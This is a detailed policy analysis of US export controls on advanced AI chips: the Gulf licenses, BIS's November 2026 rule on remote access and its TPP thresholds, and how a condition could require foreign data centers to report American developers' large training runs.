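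The change matters more for a reporting duty than the 2025 approvals did, because BIS can no longer put license conditions on these buyers' new chips. The older conditions may have ended too, because under the EAR a license's conditions generally end once the goods no longer need a license. G42 might therefore have owed BIS reports for less than eight months, unless BIS required it to accept similar terms to join the approved list.

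BIS could have asked companies for commitments before adding them to the list, since it decides on each company individually. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) mentions "some limitations" on shipments of advanced chips. But a commitment made to get onto a list is easier to negotiate away than a regulation, and outsiders may never see it.

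In November 2026, BIS restored its earlier license requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to Morrison Foerster. The UAE left D:4 in July, but Saudi Arabia is still in it. Humain therefore still needs a license for more chips, and BIS can still attach conditions.

### American developers as tenants

OpenAI is the most prominent American developer expected to use the Abu Dhabi campus. It is a partner in Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 plans to build there. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) gives 2026 as the start date for the cluster's first 200 megawatts. Microsoft, which also trains its own models, runs data centers in the UAE and uses its chips there to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In November 2025, Elon Musk's xAI announced plans with Humain for a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia.

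The UAE's plans have changed since Iran named the campus as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the country intends to replace the single site with a network of smaller, hardened ones. But the first two buildings, which total 200 megawatts, were complete by December, according to *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026). At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that is enough for roughly 140,000 H100s, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in three weeks at 40 percent of full speed.

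These sites could therefore host some very large training runs. But Microsoft describes its UAE chips as a way to give customers access to finished models, and a developer might prefer to train at home and use Abu Dhabi to serve users in the region.

No published term in these deals appears to require anyone to tell BIS about an American developer's training run. A license application does name the end user and describe what the chips are for. If OpenAI or Microsoft is the end user, BIS therefore knows that the company is there and roughly how much computing power it has, but not necessarily that it has started a particular run. If an approved Emirati company buys the chips without a license and rents them out, BIS does not receive an application at all.

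### What is secret

All of this depends on documents the public cannot read. Section 1761(h) of ECRA protects license information from disclosure, and BIS usually publishes only totals or summaries, as it did for applications involving Chinese companies on the Entity List (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). The conditions in the Gulf licenses, the full agreements between the governments and any commitments G42 made to get onto the approved list could all contain unannounced duties. The lack of a published duty to report training runs is therefore only weak evidence that no such duty exists.

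The public evidence makes an extensive duty seem somewhat unlikely. BIS has left American customers out of nearly every screening rule it has published, and it would be surprising if it had quietly done the opposite in the Gulf. But the 2024 data center program required operators to list all their customers, including American ones, and BIS could easily have reused that language for G42 and Humain.

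Congress could find out whether the "reporting requirements" in the Humain license include tenants' training runs. Under ECRA, BIS must give license information to a committee with jurisdiction if its chairman or senior minority member asks, so Mast or a successor could request the license. BIS (2023) has said that it honors such requests, but it has not always done so quickly. The House Foreign Affairs Committee complained in *BIS Oversight Request Renewal* (2023) that a request from November 2020 had produced one small batch of documents, more than six months later. Mast's release of the China data shows that a chairman can also make such information public.

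## The remote access rule of November 2026

The Gulf licenses bound a handful of companies, and their terms stayed mostly secret. In November 2026, BIS returned to public rules that apply to everyone. Its interim final rule on remote access took effect on November 19. The rule requires companies to get a license before sending advanced chips to any foreign data center that will supply a lot of computing power to customers headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country. Companies also need a license to send these chips to most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule also repeals most of the AI diffusion rule.

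Foreign operators now have a strong reason to find out who their customers are, who owns those customers and, in one case, what the customers are computing. BIS was not targeting American developers, and operators mainly need to identify them so they can stop investigating them. But the rule does require chip exporters to file one kind of report about American companies abroad.

### The government's reasoning

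The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from avoiding the limits on chip shipments by renting the same chips in a third country. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) The press release also credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with ordering and writing the rule, which is unusual for an agency announcing its own regulation. Anyone who wants BIS to change the rule or add a reporting duty may therefore have to convince officials outside BIS.

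BIS argues in the rule that computing power on this scale could help foreign militaries and intelligence services develop weapons, carry out cyber-espionage, steal algorithms and spread disinformation. It calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" because companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau already needed a license to receive the chips themselves. *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (Tang, 2026) describes the rule as the latest step to keep China from training its best models on American chips. It also mentions, as background, the suspicion that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, had diverted Nvidia chips to China.

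The basic argument is sound, since a company does not have to own chips to train a model on them. But BIS regulates renting less strictly than buying. It will review applications under the new control case by case, whereas its January 2026 policy was normally to refuse chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary may therefore have a better chance of renting 1,000 H100s than of buying them. BIS may have reasoned that an operator can cut off a tenant more easily than anyone can take back a chip.

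The rule also leaves a large gap for data centers in the United States. It applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and a data center in Virginia doesn't ordinarily get its chips in any of these ways. A Chinese company can still rent computing power there without the operator needing a license under the new control. The customer identification rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would cover such rentals, but the department has not finalized it.

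### Which chips and customers count

The new control is section 744.24 of the EAR. Morrison Foerster explains that it covers the two main entries for advanced chips on the US control list, 3A090 and 4A090, except for high-bandwidth memory. It also covers related software and technology, and products that perform like the chips and computers in those entries but that BIS lists under another heading, such as encryption.

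The rule covers data centers "wherever located" and depends on where the customer, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes the restrictions as applying to data centers in countries under US arms embargoes. A data center in Norway falls under the rule if ByteDance rents enough of the chips. A data center that belongs to G42 probably would too, even though the UAE's approved companies no longer need a license to import chips, because section 744.24 regulates how chips are used rather than where they are sent.

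BIS worded the control to block some obvious workarounds. It covers "direct or indirect" access, so an operator cannot avoid it by renting to a cloud company in Singapore that rents to ByteDance. It also covers computing power supplied "to or for" a company, so it would apply if a Singaporean firm rented the chips in its own name and trained a model on ByteDance's behalf.

Companies also cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into a larger foreign product if anyone in the supply chain knows of the prohibited use. In that case, according to Morrison Foerster, they cannot rely on the EAR's usual allowance for small amounts of US content.

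### What the exporter has to know

The license requirement applies only if the company has "knowledge", when it ships or transfers the chips, that they will serve such a customer. As elsewhere in the EAR, awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge.

Suppose a server maker sells 2,000 H100s to a Norwegian operator. If the operator has mentioned that ByteDance will rent half of them, the server maker needs a license. It probably also needs one if the operator hasn't said who will rent them but has only had Chinese customers. If the server maker asked about customers, received a credible list of European ones and saw no warning signs, it can ship without a license, even if the operator later turns out to have lied.

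The knowledge test makes the operator's answers important to the seller, but BIS may not see them. If the operator truthfully answers that its only large customer is a developer in San Francisco, section 744.24 does not require a license, so BIS receives no application naming the developer.

### The limit of 12,000,000 TPP

BIS regulates only what it calls a "significant" volume of computing power, which means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,830, so the limit in H100s is:

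12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758

About 760 H100s would draw roughly one megawatt, a tenth of the data center size at which BIS's 2025 guidance recommended extra scrutiny. Because BIS set the limit in TPP, it allows fewer chips as they get faster. The limit for Nvidia's GB300 is at most about 300 chips, or around four full racks.

This is very low compared with the largest training runs. At 40 percent of full speed, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the diffusion rule's model controls. In 90 days they could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴, or one forty-third of the threshold.

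BIS defends the limit by saying that this many chips is enough for "training or running of advanced SI models". This is clearly true of running them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits in the memory of 13 H100s, so a customer just under the limit could already run dozens of copies. The claim is doubtful for training, unless "advanced" includes models well behind the best. But a low limit has a practical advantage, because a customer can rent from several data centers at once. If BIS had set the limit at 50,000 chips, a Chinese company could have obtained an enormous amount of computing power by renting just under that number from each of a few data centers.

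TPP is open to criticism as a measure because it doesn't account for how long the customer keeps the chips. A company that rents 700 H100s for two years is under the limit, while one that rents 800 for an afternoon is over it, even though the first company could do almost 4,000 times as much work. A limit on total operations would better fit the government's worry about training, but it would be harder for exporters to apply because nobody knows at the time of sale how long each future tenant will stay.

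### Adding up customers and sites

It is unclear whether an operator has to add together the computing power it supplies to unrelated customers. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s in the same building, each has about 1.6 million TPP, and together they have about 15.8 million. BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" in one part of its preamble and for "companies" in another. Law firms' summaries differ in the same way. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, from Wiley Rein, describes a limit on what a data center supplies to an entity, while Morrison Foerster writes of companies. The word "aggregate" in the limit suggests that the ten customers count together, and a careful operator would assume they do.

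Operators also have to add up the TPP of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster summarizes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator rents a Chinese customer 400 H100s in Johor and another 400 in Singapore, neither site exceeds the limit, but together they do, at about 12.7 million TPP. The operator needs a license only if the sites are linked.

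Most large cloud companies connect their data centers in some way, so how the rule applies to them depends largely on how much sharing makes two sites "a unified whole". Pooled systems raise a similar problem, because a Chinese customer of a 50,000-chip pool might use only 200 chips on a typical day but could, in principle, access all of them.

Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider using separate machines for customers from D:5 countries and Macau. Separation would make compliance much easier and give the operator a precise record of which customers use which machines, at least for the machines serving that group. The firm also suggests that industry use the comment period to comment on both the size of the limit and the method of counting toward it.

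BIS cannot easily close one gap by adding up a customer's chips across sites. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, and no operator would be over the limit unless the company networked the chips into a single system. None of the operators would know about the other rentals. Only BIS could add up the rentals, and only if operators reported customers below the limit.

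### Chips already in place

The control still applies after the chips have arrived. If a data center starts supplying a significant amount of computing power to a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs a license at that point. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the company holding the chips had no part in the original sale.

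The rule lets BIS regulate chips that it released without conditions, by requiring a license for a particular change in use. For example, a Norwegian operator could have bought 5,000 H100s in 2024 without a license or any promises to BIS. If ByteDance asks to rent 1,000 of them in January 2027, the operator will have to apply to BIS for a license. It would not need one to rent the same 1,000 chips to a developer from San Francisco.

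Existing services get a grace period. Data centers that were already supplying such customers before the rule came out have 90 days from November 19 to obtain a license, which means until February 17, 2027. They have to obtain it by then, so applying on the last day will not do. (Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have a separate 30-day allowance, subject to conditions.)

An operator that continues without a license will "face future export restrictions". BIS probably chose this threat because its usual threat would be hard to apply. If a Chinese customer keeps using the same chips in the same way, nobody is exporting, reexporting or transferring anything, so it is unclear what the operator would need a license for. But BIS can refuse to let the operator have more chips, which would seriously hurt a growing cloud company but might barely affect one that plans to run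 its current machines until they wear out.

### Whether earlier deployments were legal

For operators with Chinese customers, the deadline is a smaller worry than BIS's assertions in the rule about the legal status of their earlier business. Morrison Foerster thinks those assertions are open to challenge. If chips reached these operators' data centers illegally, General Prohibition 10 could make it an offense to keep using or servicing the chips.

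The operators can cite BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions that selling remote computing was not an export. The grace period also helps their case, because it would be strange for BIS to give companies 90 days to get a license for something it believed had been illegal all along.

BIS's best argument may rest on the word "for" in its preamble, which describes the older license requirement as covering chips exported "for" companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. Holland & Knight (2026) describes the same requirement as covering chips "destined to" such companies. If an operator bought 5,000 H100s specifically to fill a contract with one Chinese tenant and let that tenant control the machines, BIS could argue that the chips were for the tenant from the start. The argument is much less convincing for an ordinary cloud service with hundreds of customers.

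An operator with large Chinese customers cannot safely assume that the relief BIS gave bona fide operators in May 2026 will still protect it after February.

### Who has to check the customers

BIS says that chip exporters, data centers and foreign chip factories must perform "robust due diligence on their customers." Exporters investigate the data centers, data centers investigate the companies that rent their chips, and factories investigate the companies that design the chips they make.

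Operators must look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. This search is broader than necessary to determine whether a license is required, since that depends only on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. If a Chinese investment fund owns 15 percent of a developer in San Francisco, a Norwegian operator needs no license to serve the developer but is still supposed to identify the fund.

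A conscientious operator will therefore also have a file on each American customer, with its legal name, headquarters and owners. The operator needs these facts to establish that the customer is American, which the old customer lists under the 2024 data center program did not require. Collecting them is most of the work that a duty to identify US developers would involve.

BIS presents the checks as part of complying with the license requirement. Its summary of the rule mentions no duty to report the results and does not define "robust", though BIS's 2025 guidance to chip sellers probably gives a fair idea of what the word means.

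Indirect customers will be the hardest to check. If an operator rents 10,000 H100s to another cloud company, it may have no contact with the people who use them, and about 760 of the chips are enough to create a problem. The operator would have to require the cloud company to screen its own customers and keep a running total of the computing power that goes to those from D:5 countries and Macau.

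### The exemption for recommender systems

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products an online store displays or which videos appear in a social media feed. BIS decided these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption matters a great deal commercially, because recommendations are central to the business of China's largest internet companies.

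The exemption is also the part of section 744.24 that depends on what a customer does with the chips. Suppose a Chinese online retailer rents 2,000 H100s in Norway, well over the limit. If it uses them all for recommendations, nobody needs a license. If it moves 1,000 of them to training a general language model, about 15.8 million TPP falls outside the exemption, and the operator needs a license. An operator that wants to rely on the exemption therefore has to know what the customer is using the chips for throughout the rental.

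The easiest method is for the operator to ask the retailer what the model is for. The operator could put the answer in the contract as a promise and require the retailer to report any change. But the retailer has a reason to claim an exempt purpose, and the boundary of the exemption is blurry because a company can build a recommender on top of a general language model. If the retailer trains such a model for its store and then also sells it as a chatbot, only part of the training served an exempt purpose.

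Morrison Foerster separately addresses how the exemption interacts with the 90-day deadline. In the preamble, BIS places the exemption directly after the deadline, which suggests that a data center already running recommendations for a Chinese customer can continue without a license.

The exemption is a useful precedent for a duty to report training runs. Cloud companies have long argued that they cannot see what their customers run. An operator that assures BIS that its Chinese tenant uses 2,000 chips only for recommendations will find it harder to claim that it cannot tell whether an American tenant is training a model. However, the operator may be relying only on the Chinese tenant's word, and the rule does not require American tenants to give a similar assurance.

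### Five more countries

The second main part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, because BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The requirement applies regardless of who the buyer's customers are, so even a Malaysian operator whose only tenant is a university hospital in Kuala Lumpur needs a license.

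The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also threatens import restrictions, new license requirements and a worse status under US export controls for governments that tolerate evasion of the rule. It may put foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS gives no country-by-country evidence for its choice of countries and does not show that new licenses would reduce smuggling more than better enforcement of the old rules. The first complaint is fair. Chinese companies' search for computing power in Southeast Asia is well known, but the case for including Brazil is less obvious, and a government that wants to get off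 the list would need to know why it was included. The second complaint is weaker, because a license application gives enforcement officials the buyer's name and the chips' destination address before anything ships.

The requirement gives BIS far more opportunities to attach conditions. BIS can now make a Malaysian operator's next shipment depend on security measures, customer lists or anything else the law permits. It still has no such opportunity in Norway or Japan, unless the operator wants to serve large customers from D:5 countries or Macau. BIS could change that by adding countries, but it has tied that power to the risk of diversion. If its aim were to learn about American training runs, it would be hard to show that Norway posed such a risk.

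### The exclusion for US companies

The five-country license requirement does not apply to chips destined for a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in the United States, "provided certain reporting requirements are met". This exclusion does not extend to section 744.24, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs permission to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer.

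Here is when new chips need a license, depending on who will use them:

| Data center | All customers American | Chinese customer renting 1,000 H100s for training |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian operator in Norway | No license | License |
| Malaysian operator in Malaysia | License | License |
| American operator in Malaysia | No license, but the exporter reports | License |
| Any operator in the United States | No license | No license |

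The exporter, reexporter or transferor does the reporting, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS does not specify what the reports contain in its summary of the rule. To check that a shipment qualified, BIS would need at least the names of the recipient and its ultimate parent, and presumably the number of chips and the address of the site. A chip seller knows all of this from the sale, but it usually does not know who will rent the chips afterward, as the Semiconductor Industry Association told BIS in 2025. The reports are therefore very unlikely to cover tenants' training runs.

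When BIS exempted American companies from the license requirement, it also arranged to receive reports about them. What it learns about the San Francisco developer depends on whose chips the developer uses in Malaysia. If the developer builds its own data center there, the exporter's report should name it. If it rents from an American cloud company, the report should name the cloud company. If it rents from a Malaysian operator, the exclusion probably does not apply and there is no such report, though BIS may see the developer's name in the operator's license application.

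The last case is not entirely clear. According to Morrison Foerster, the exclusion covers American "ultimate consignees or end users". If the developer leased the Malaysian operator's whole site for three years, the chip seller might argue that the developer was the end user, claim the exclusion and name the developer in its report. BIS might well reject that argument, because a tenant that logs in from San Francisco never receives the chips. But an operator that wanted to avoid the license process would still have a good reason to try it, and would disclose its American tenant in doing so.

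These reports would show BIS where American-owned chips are located in five countries, which it could use to work out where a large training run was possible. They would not show whether a run had taken place or how large it was.

### What survives of the diffusion rule

The rule also repeals the AI diffusion rule, which had remained law even though BIS refused to enforce most of it. BIS had been working on the repeal for some time. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reports that the White House budget office received a final rule on the subject in February, and that BIS's earlier regulatory agenda had promised to rescind "portions" of the diffusion rule and replace it with a more streamlined framework. If the November rule is that framework, it is simpler mainly because it leaves out most countries.

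BIS removed the worldwide license requirement, under which a Norwegian buyer would have needed permission. It also removed several license exceptions and ECCN 4E091, the control on the weights of closed AI models. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which helps chips and components move between companies in the manufacturing chain. The rule's worldwide scope is more important for data centers, because without it BIS would have trouble applying section 744.24 to many chips made in Taiwan.

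BIS describes the new control as an extension of the license requirement for companies with a Chinese parent, so it evidently intends to keep that requirement, which the diffusion rule had incorporated.

With ECCN 4E091 gone, the EAR no longer control model weights by the size of the training run, and they no longer contain the threshold of 10²⁶ operations or the method of counting toward it. Under red flag 28, cloud providers were supposed to ask certain customers whether they would export a controlled model. That question no longer applies, and BIS may have deleted the red flag too, since it amended the part of the EAR that contains it. If BIS wanted operators to report large training runs, it would have to define "large" again.

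BIS also made a change that affects chip factories more than data centers. Factories must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data center chips unless they can establish otherwise, and BIS now allows fewer ways to do so when the chip's designer is in a country for which a license is required. BIS wants to see which companies are trying to have their own AI chips made abroad, because they could otherwise use this route to avoid restrictions on buying or renting Nvidia's chips.

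### The comment period

Johnson reports that BIS issued the rule without first asking for comments, citing its authority under ECRA. An interim final rule takes effect immediately, and the agency can revise it after hearing from the public. The comment period closes on January 19, 2027.

The deadline for data centers that already serve large Chinese customers comes 29 days later. Their operators will probably have to apply for licenses, or start turning customers away, before BIS has answered the industry's questions about how to count toward the 12,000,000 threshold.

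## How a reporting condition for US developers' training runs would work

Suppose a developer in San Francisco wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, starting on January 4, 2027 and finishing in 90 days. (The AI diffusion rule's controls on model weights began at that size, and BIS has not set another threshold since removing them.) The developer is short of chips at home, so it rents H100s from a foreign operator that has no customers from China or any other D:5 country.

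Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so the chips together have to perform:

10²⁶ ÷ 7.776 million seconds ≈ 1.29 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

At 40 percent of its full speed, one H100 performs about 3.96 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The developer therefore needs:

1.29 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 3.96 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 32,500 chips

32,500 × 15,830 ≈ 514 million TPP

These chips would draw roughly 45 megawatts. The chip count depends on the assumed 40 percent. At 30 percent the developer would need about 43,000 chips, and at 50 percent about 26,000. With GB300s it would need about 13,000.

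The cluster is about 43 times the size at which BIS becomes concerned about a Chinese customer. If the customer were American, the information BIS received would depend on which country the data center is in.

### Norway

A Norwegian operator can buy all 32,500 chips without a license. The seller will probably ask whether any large customers come from D:5 countries or Macau, and the operator will check who owns the San Francisco developer so that it can answer. Once the operator has established that the owners are American, it can end its check, and BIS learns nothing about the developer or the run.

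The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have more power over this operator if ByteDance were also a tenant. BIS requires a license for chips "destined for use in data centers" that supply a lot of computing power to companies like ByteDance. Read literally, this requirement covers every advanced chip bound for the building, including those the American developer will use, so BIS could attach conditions to the whole shipment. An operator that turns ByteDance away avoids the license and its conditions.

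### The United Arab Emirates

If the operator is G42 or another company on BIS's approved list, it has not needed a license for new chips since July 2026, so the result is the same as in Norway. The result would differ only if G42 made unpublished commitments to join the list, or if reporting terms from its 2025 license still apply.

An Emirati operator not on the list presumably still needs a license, since the list would otherwise have little purpose. BIS could require that operator to report the run. But a developer looking for 32,500 chips in Abu Dhabi is much more likely to rent from G42.

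### Malaysia

Of the three countries, Malaysia is the only one where the chips clearly need a BIS license. A Malaysian operator that orders them today has to state their total TPP, location and intended use. If the operator has already signed the San Francisco developer as a customer, it will probably name the developer to support its application. BIS could approve the application on condition that the operator report large training runs.

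This can fail depending on when the operator bought the chips and when it signed the developer. If the operator bought the chips in 2025, it needed no license, so BIS has no application on file. If it applies now but signs the developer six months after delivery, it might state in its application only that it plans to offer AI cloud services.

BIS might get a report even about older chips if the operator handed the whole cluster over to the developer, whose own staff then ran the machines. The Malaysian license requirement also covers transfers within the country, and under the EAR a change of end user can be a transfer. According to Morrison Foerster, the exclusion for American companies is subject to reporting by the "exporter, reexporter, or transferor", so BIS could argue that the operator was a transferor and had to report. The argument is weak for an ordinary rental, which BIS still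 does not treat as an export.

### If the developer owns the chips

Some developers prefer to buy the chips and rent only the building, power and cooling. The operator may then know very little about the computers inside.

| Location | Developer rents the chips | Developer owns the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | BIS receives nothing | BIS receives nothing |
| United Arab Emirates | Nothing if the operator is on the approved list, apart from any secret commitments | Probably a license application, unless the developer is on the approved list |
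| Malaysia | A license application for new chips, which may name the developer | The exporter's report, which should name the developer |

In Malaysia, BIS is more likely to learn the developer's name if the developer owns the chips, but the export then doesn't need a license. The exporter reports the sale, but nobody has to report what happens after it.

### A customer that passes leaves no report

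BIS designed its screening rules to find forbidden customers, so an operator that finds none has nothing to tell BIS.

Even if the Norwegian operator screened the developer more rigorously and identified every shareholder, BIS still wouldn't learn about the training run. The operator needs a separate instruction to send BIS some of the information it has collected, and it would need to ask at least one new question, about what the customer intends to train.

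The missing instruction should be fairly easy to write, since BIS wrote one for the twice-yearly customer lists in its 2024 program. Finding a license to put the instruction in is much harder.

### Where there is no license to attach it to

BIS now requires licenses for advanced chips going to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and to the five countries it added in November. Most close US allies are in none of these groups. A reporting condition limited to today's licenses would therefore cover the run in Johor but not the same run in Norway. Developers who cared enough about secrecy might move their runs to Norway in response.

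BIS could try to fix this in several ways.

The US government could add Norway to the list of countries to which chip exports need a license. But that list is for countries with a high risk of diversion, and nobody has argued that Norway is one of them.

BIS could bring back the diffusion rule's worldwide license requirement and then exempt allied buyers that agree to report. As with that rule's certificates, a Norwegian operator would file a form instead of waiting for a decision. However, BIS would first have to reimpose a license requirement on dozens of friendly countries, and it abandoned the last one partly because those countries objected.

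A narrower option is to tie the license requirement to how a data center will use the chips, as the November rule does. BIS could require a license for chips bound for any foreign data center that will rent more than a certain amount of computing power to one customer for training, and exempt operators that agree to report. This would not affect ordinary Norwegian data centers, but the operator in the example would have to either report or apply for a license. This seems like the best option, because it covers allied countries without treating every buyer in them as a suspect.

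BIS could also attach the reporting condition to a license that an operator needs for a site in another country. If the Norwegian company wanted chips for a second site in Malaysia, BIS could grant that license on condition that the company report large runs at all its sites. The diffusion rule set limits on universal VEUs' computing power worldwide, so there is some precedent for company-wide terms. But this approach would not reach an operator that builds only in its home country.

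All four would need political will that is hard to see at the moment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented the November rule as a measure against circumvention, and in the same press release said the United States was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology". Requiring new paperwork from Norwegian data centers with American customers would not obviously serve either aim. Whether Congress has given BIS the power to require it is a separate question.

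### What the condition would have to say

Most of the parts already exist somewhere in BIS's current or former rules, although BIS has never put them together.

| Element | Closest existing model | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Covered customers | Tests based on headquarters and ultimate parent | Using them to report American tenants |
| Compute trigger | The 12,000,000 TPP limit; the diffusion rule's 10²⁶ operations | Counting how long a customer keeps the chips |
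| Facts reported | The 2024 list of customers and their "utilization" | Dates and expected size of a training run |
| Timing | Certificates due before large shipments under the diffusion rule | A deadline set by a customer's work instead of a shipment |
| Resellers and subtenants | The November rule's "direct or indirect" access | Sending BIS the names of lawful subtenants |
| Chips already delivered | The November rule's control on changes in use | Reports on a lawful use of chips that BIS released without conditions |

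#### Which customers

BIS could reuse its standard wording and cover any customer "headquartered in, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in, the United States". The condition would then apply to the San Francisco developer even if it signed the lease through a subsidiary in Singapore. The wording would work badly for a joint venture with two equal parents, because BIS has not explained how to identify the ultimate parent in that case.

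A condition covering every customer above the trigger, regardless of nationality, might be better. The operator would not have to determine whether a customer was American before knowing whether to report. American developers would also have less reason to complain that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was watching them and ignoring their British rivals. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) took this approach, with a customer list that made no distinction by nationality. But a foreign government might be much less willing to let operators send BIS information about its own companies.

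#### How much computing power

An operator cannot easily count the operations in a customer's training run, but it knows how many chips it has rented out and for how long. The trigger should therefore combine the two. One way is to multiply a customer's TPP by the number of days it has the chips, which gives a total in TPP-days. Dividing 10²⁶ operations by the number of seconds in a day and converting to TPP gives:

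10²⁶ × 16 bits ÷ (10¹² × 86,400) ≈ 18.5 billion TPP-days

That is the minimum a customer could use for such a run in 16-bit arithmetic, with the chips at full speed. The run in the example uses 514 million × 90, or about 46 billion TPP-days, which is well above that minimum.

An H100 has the same TPP for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit ones, but it performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second. A developer that trained entirely in 8-bit arithmetic could therefore reach 10²⁶ operations with half as many TPP-days. To cover such runs, BIS would have to set the trigger at about 9.3 billion TPP-days.

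The lower trigger also makes it harder to avoid a report by splitting the work. The developer in the example would have to divide its chips among six unrelated operators to stay below 9.3 billion with each, and then train one model across six companies' networks.

The condition would produce many irrelevant reports. If BIS added up each customer's use over twelve months, renting about 1,600 H100s for a year would reach the trigger, and many customers of that size only run finished models. The operator would have to ask each of them whether it was training anything, much as an operator relying on the exemption for recommender systems has to ask what its Chinese customer is doing. The operator could leave any customer that answered no out of the detailed report.

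Any such number will also become outdated. Omaar (2024) objected to computing thresholds in an earlier BIS proposal on reporting by AI developers, in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. The objection has merit here too, because the number of operations is only a rough guide to what a model can do, as BIS acknowledged in 2025. But a foreign operator can't judge how capable its customer's model is, so if the operator must do the reporting, BIS has little alternative to using computing power.

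#### What to report, and when

A useful report could be very short. For the run in Johor, the operator might tell BIS:

- the developer's legal name, headquarters and ultimate parent;
- that the developer is renting 32,500 H100s, with a combined TPP of 514 million, and the address of the site;
- that the rental runs from January 4 to April 4, 2027; and
- that the developer says it will train one model with about 10²⁶ operations.

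The operator can vouch for every item except the last, so the condition should let the operator pass on the developer's statement about that item without guaranteeing it. Otherwise a cautious operator would demand to inspect its customer's work, which would upset the customer and might expose trade secrets. BIS would not need the model's weights, design or training data.

The 2024 program's twice-yearly reports would be too slow. Requiring a report once the customer has used 9.3 billion TPP-days would be quicker, but the developer in the example would pass that point after 18 days, with a fifth of the run done. If the trigger were the amount of computing power the customer had contracted for, the operator could report before the run began. It could then send a correction at the end, because customers extend rentals, return chips early and change their minds about what to train.

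BIS would also have to decide whether to require notice or permission. The diffusion rule probably required VEUs in Malaysia to get permission before anyone trained a model this large there. Under a reporting condition, the operator would file its report and the run could go ahead without approval. Advance notice would still give officials time to call the developer if they had questions.

#### Resellers and subtenants

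If the developer rented the chips in Johor through a cloud company, a condition that covered only direct customers would miss it.

BIS dealt with a similar problem in November by covering indirect access, and in 2025 it suggested that cloud operators pass their compliance promises on to their customers. A reporting condition could likewise require the operator to write into its contract that the cloud company must identify any customer of its own above the trigger, and that the customer must do the same if it sublets.

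Reporting becomes less reliable with each additional company in the chain. The cloud company has no license and has promised BIS nothing, so if it lies, BIS can act against the operator only if the operator knew or should have known. The cloud company may also refuse to name its best customers to an operator that could compete for them. BIS could let the cloud company report directly to the government, and the operator would then need only confirmation that it had.

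#### Chips already delivered

A condition in a new license would normally cover only the chips shipped under that license. An operator with 40,000 older H100s and 10,000 new ones could run the San Francisco developer's training on the older chips without having to report it.

BIS could write the condition to cover the whole site. The operator would accept it to get the new chips, as universal VEUs would have accepted limits based on everything they owned. But an operator that has finished buying chips has no reason to agree.

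To reach that operator, BIS would have to create a new license requirement for a change in use, as it did for data centers that start serving large Chinese customers. BIS gave those data centers 90 days to get a license, and it would probably allow at least as much time for a requirement to report on US developers.

### Who has proposed something similar

Several members of Congress have proposed tying chip access to what happens with AI abroad, but none of their proposals would require a foreign operator to report an American customer's training run.

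The broadest proposal is U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders' bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It would halt construction of AI data centers in the United States until Congress passes certain safety, labor and environmental laws. It would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training or running AI models "at scale", to any country without comparable laws.

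Those laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release, protect workers from losing their jobs to AI, share the wealth that AI creates, and give local communities a say over new data centers. They would also have to stop data centers from receiving subsidies or raising anyone's electricity bill, and require them to create union jobs. The United States certainly doesn't have all of these laws, and probably no other country does either, so the bill would stop shipments to Norway, the UAE and Malaysia alike, at least in the short term.

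The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) argues that the bill's export ban would stop countries from competing to be the first to eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs or "to build an AI that destroys the planet". The ban follows from the rest of the bill, because if the United States stopped building data centers but kept selling chips abroad, the work could move overseas.

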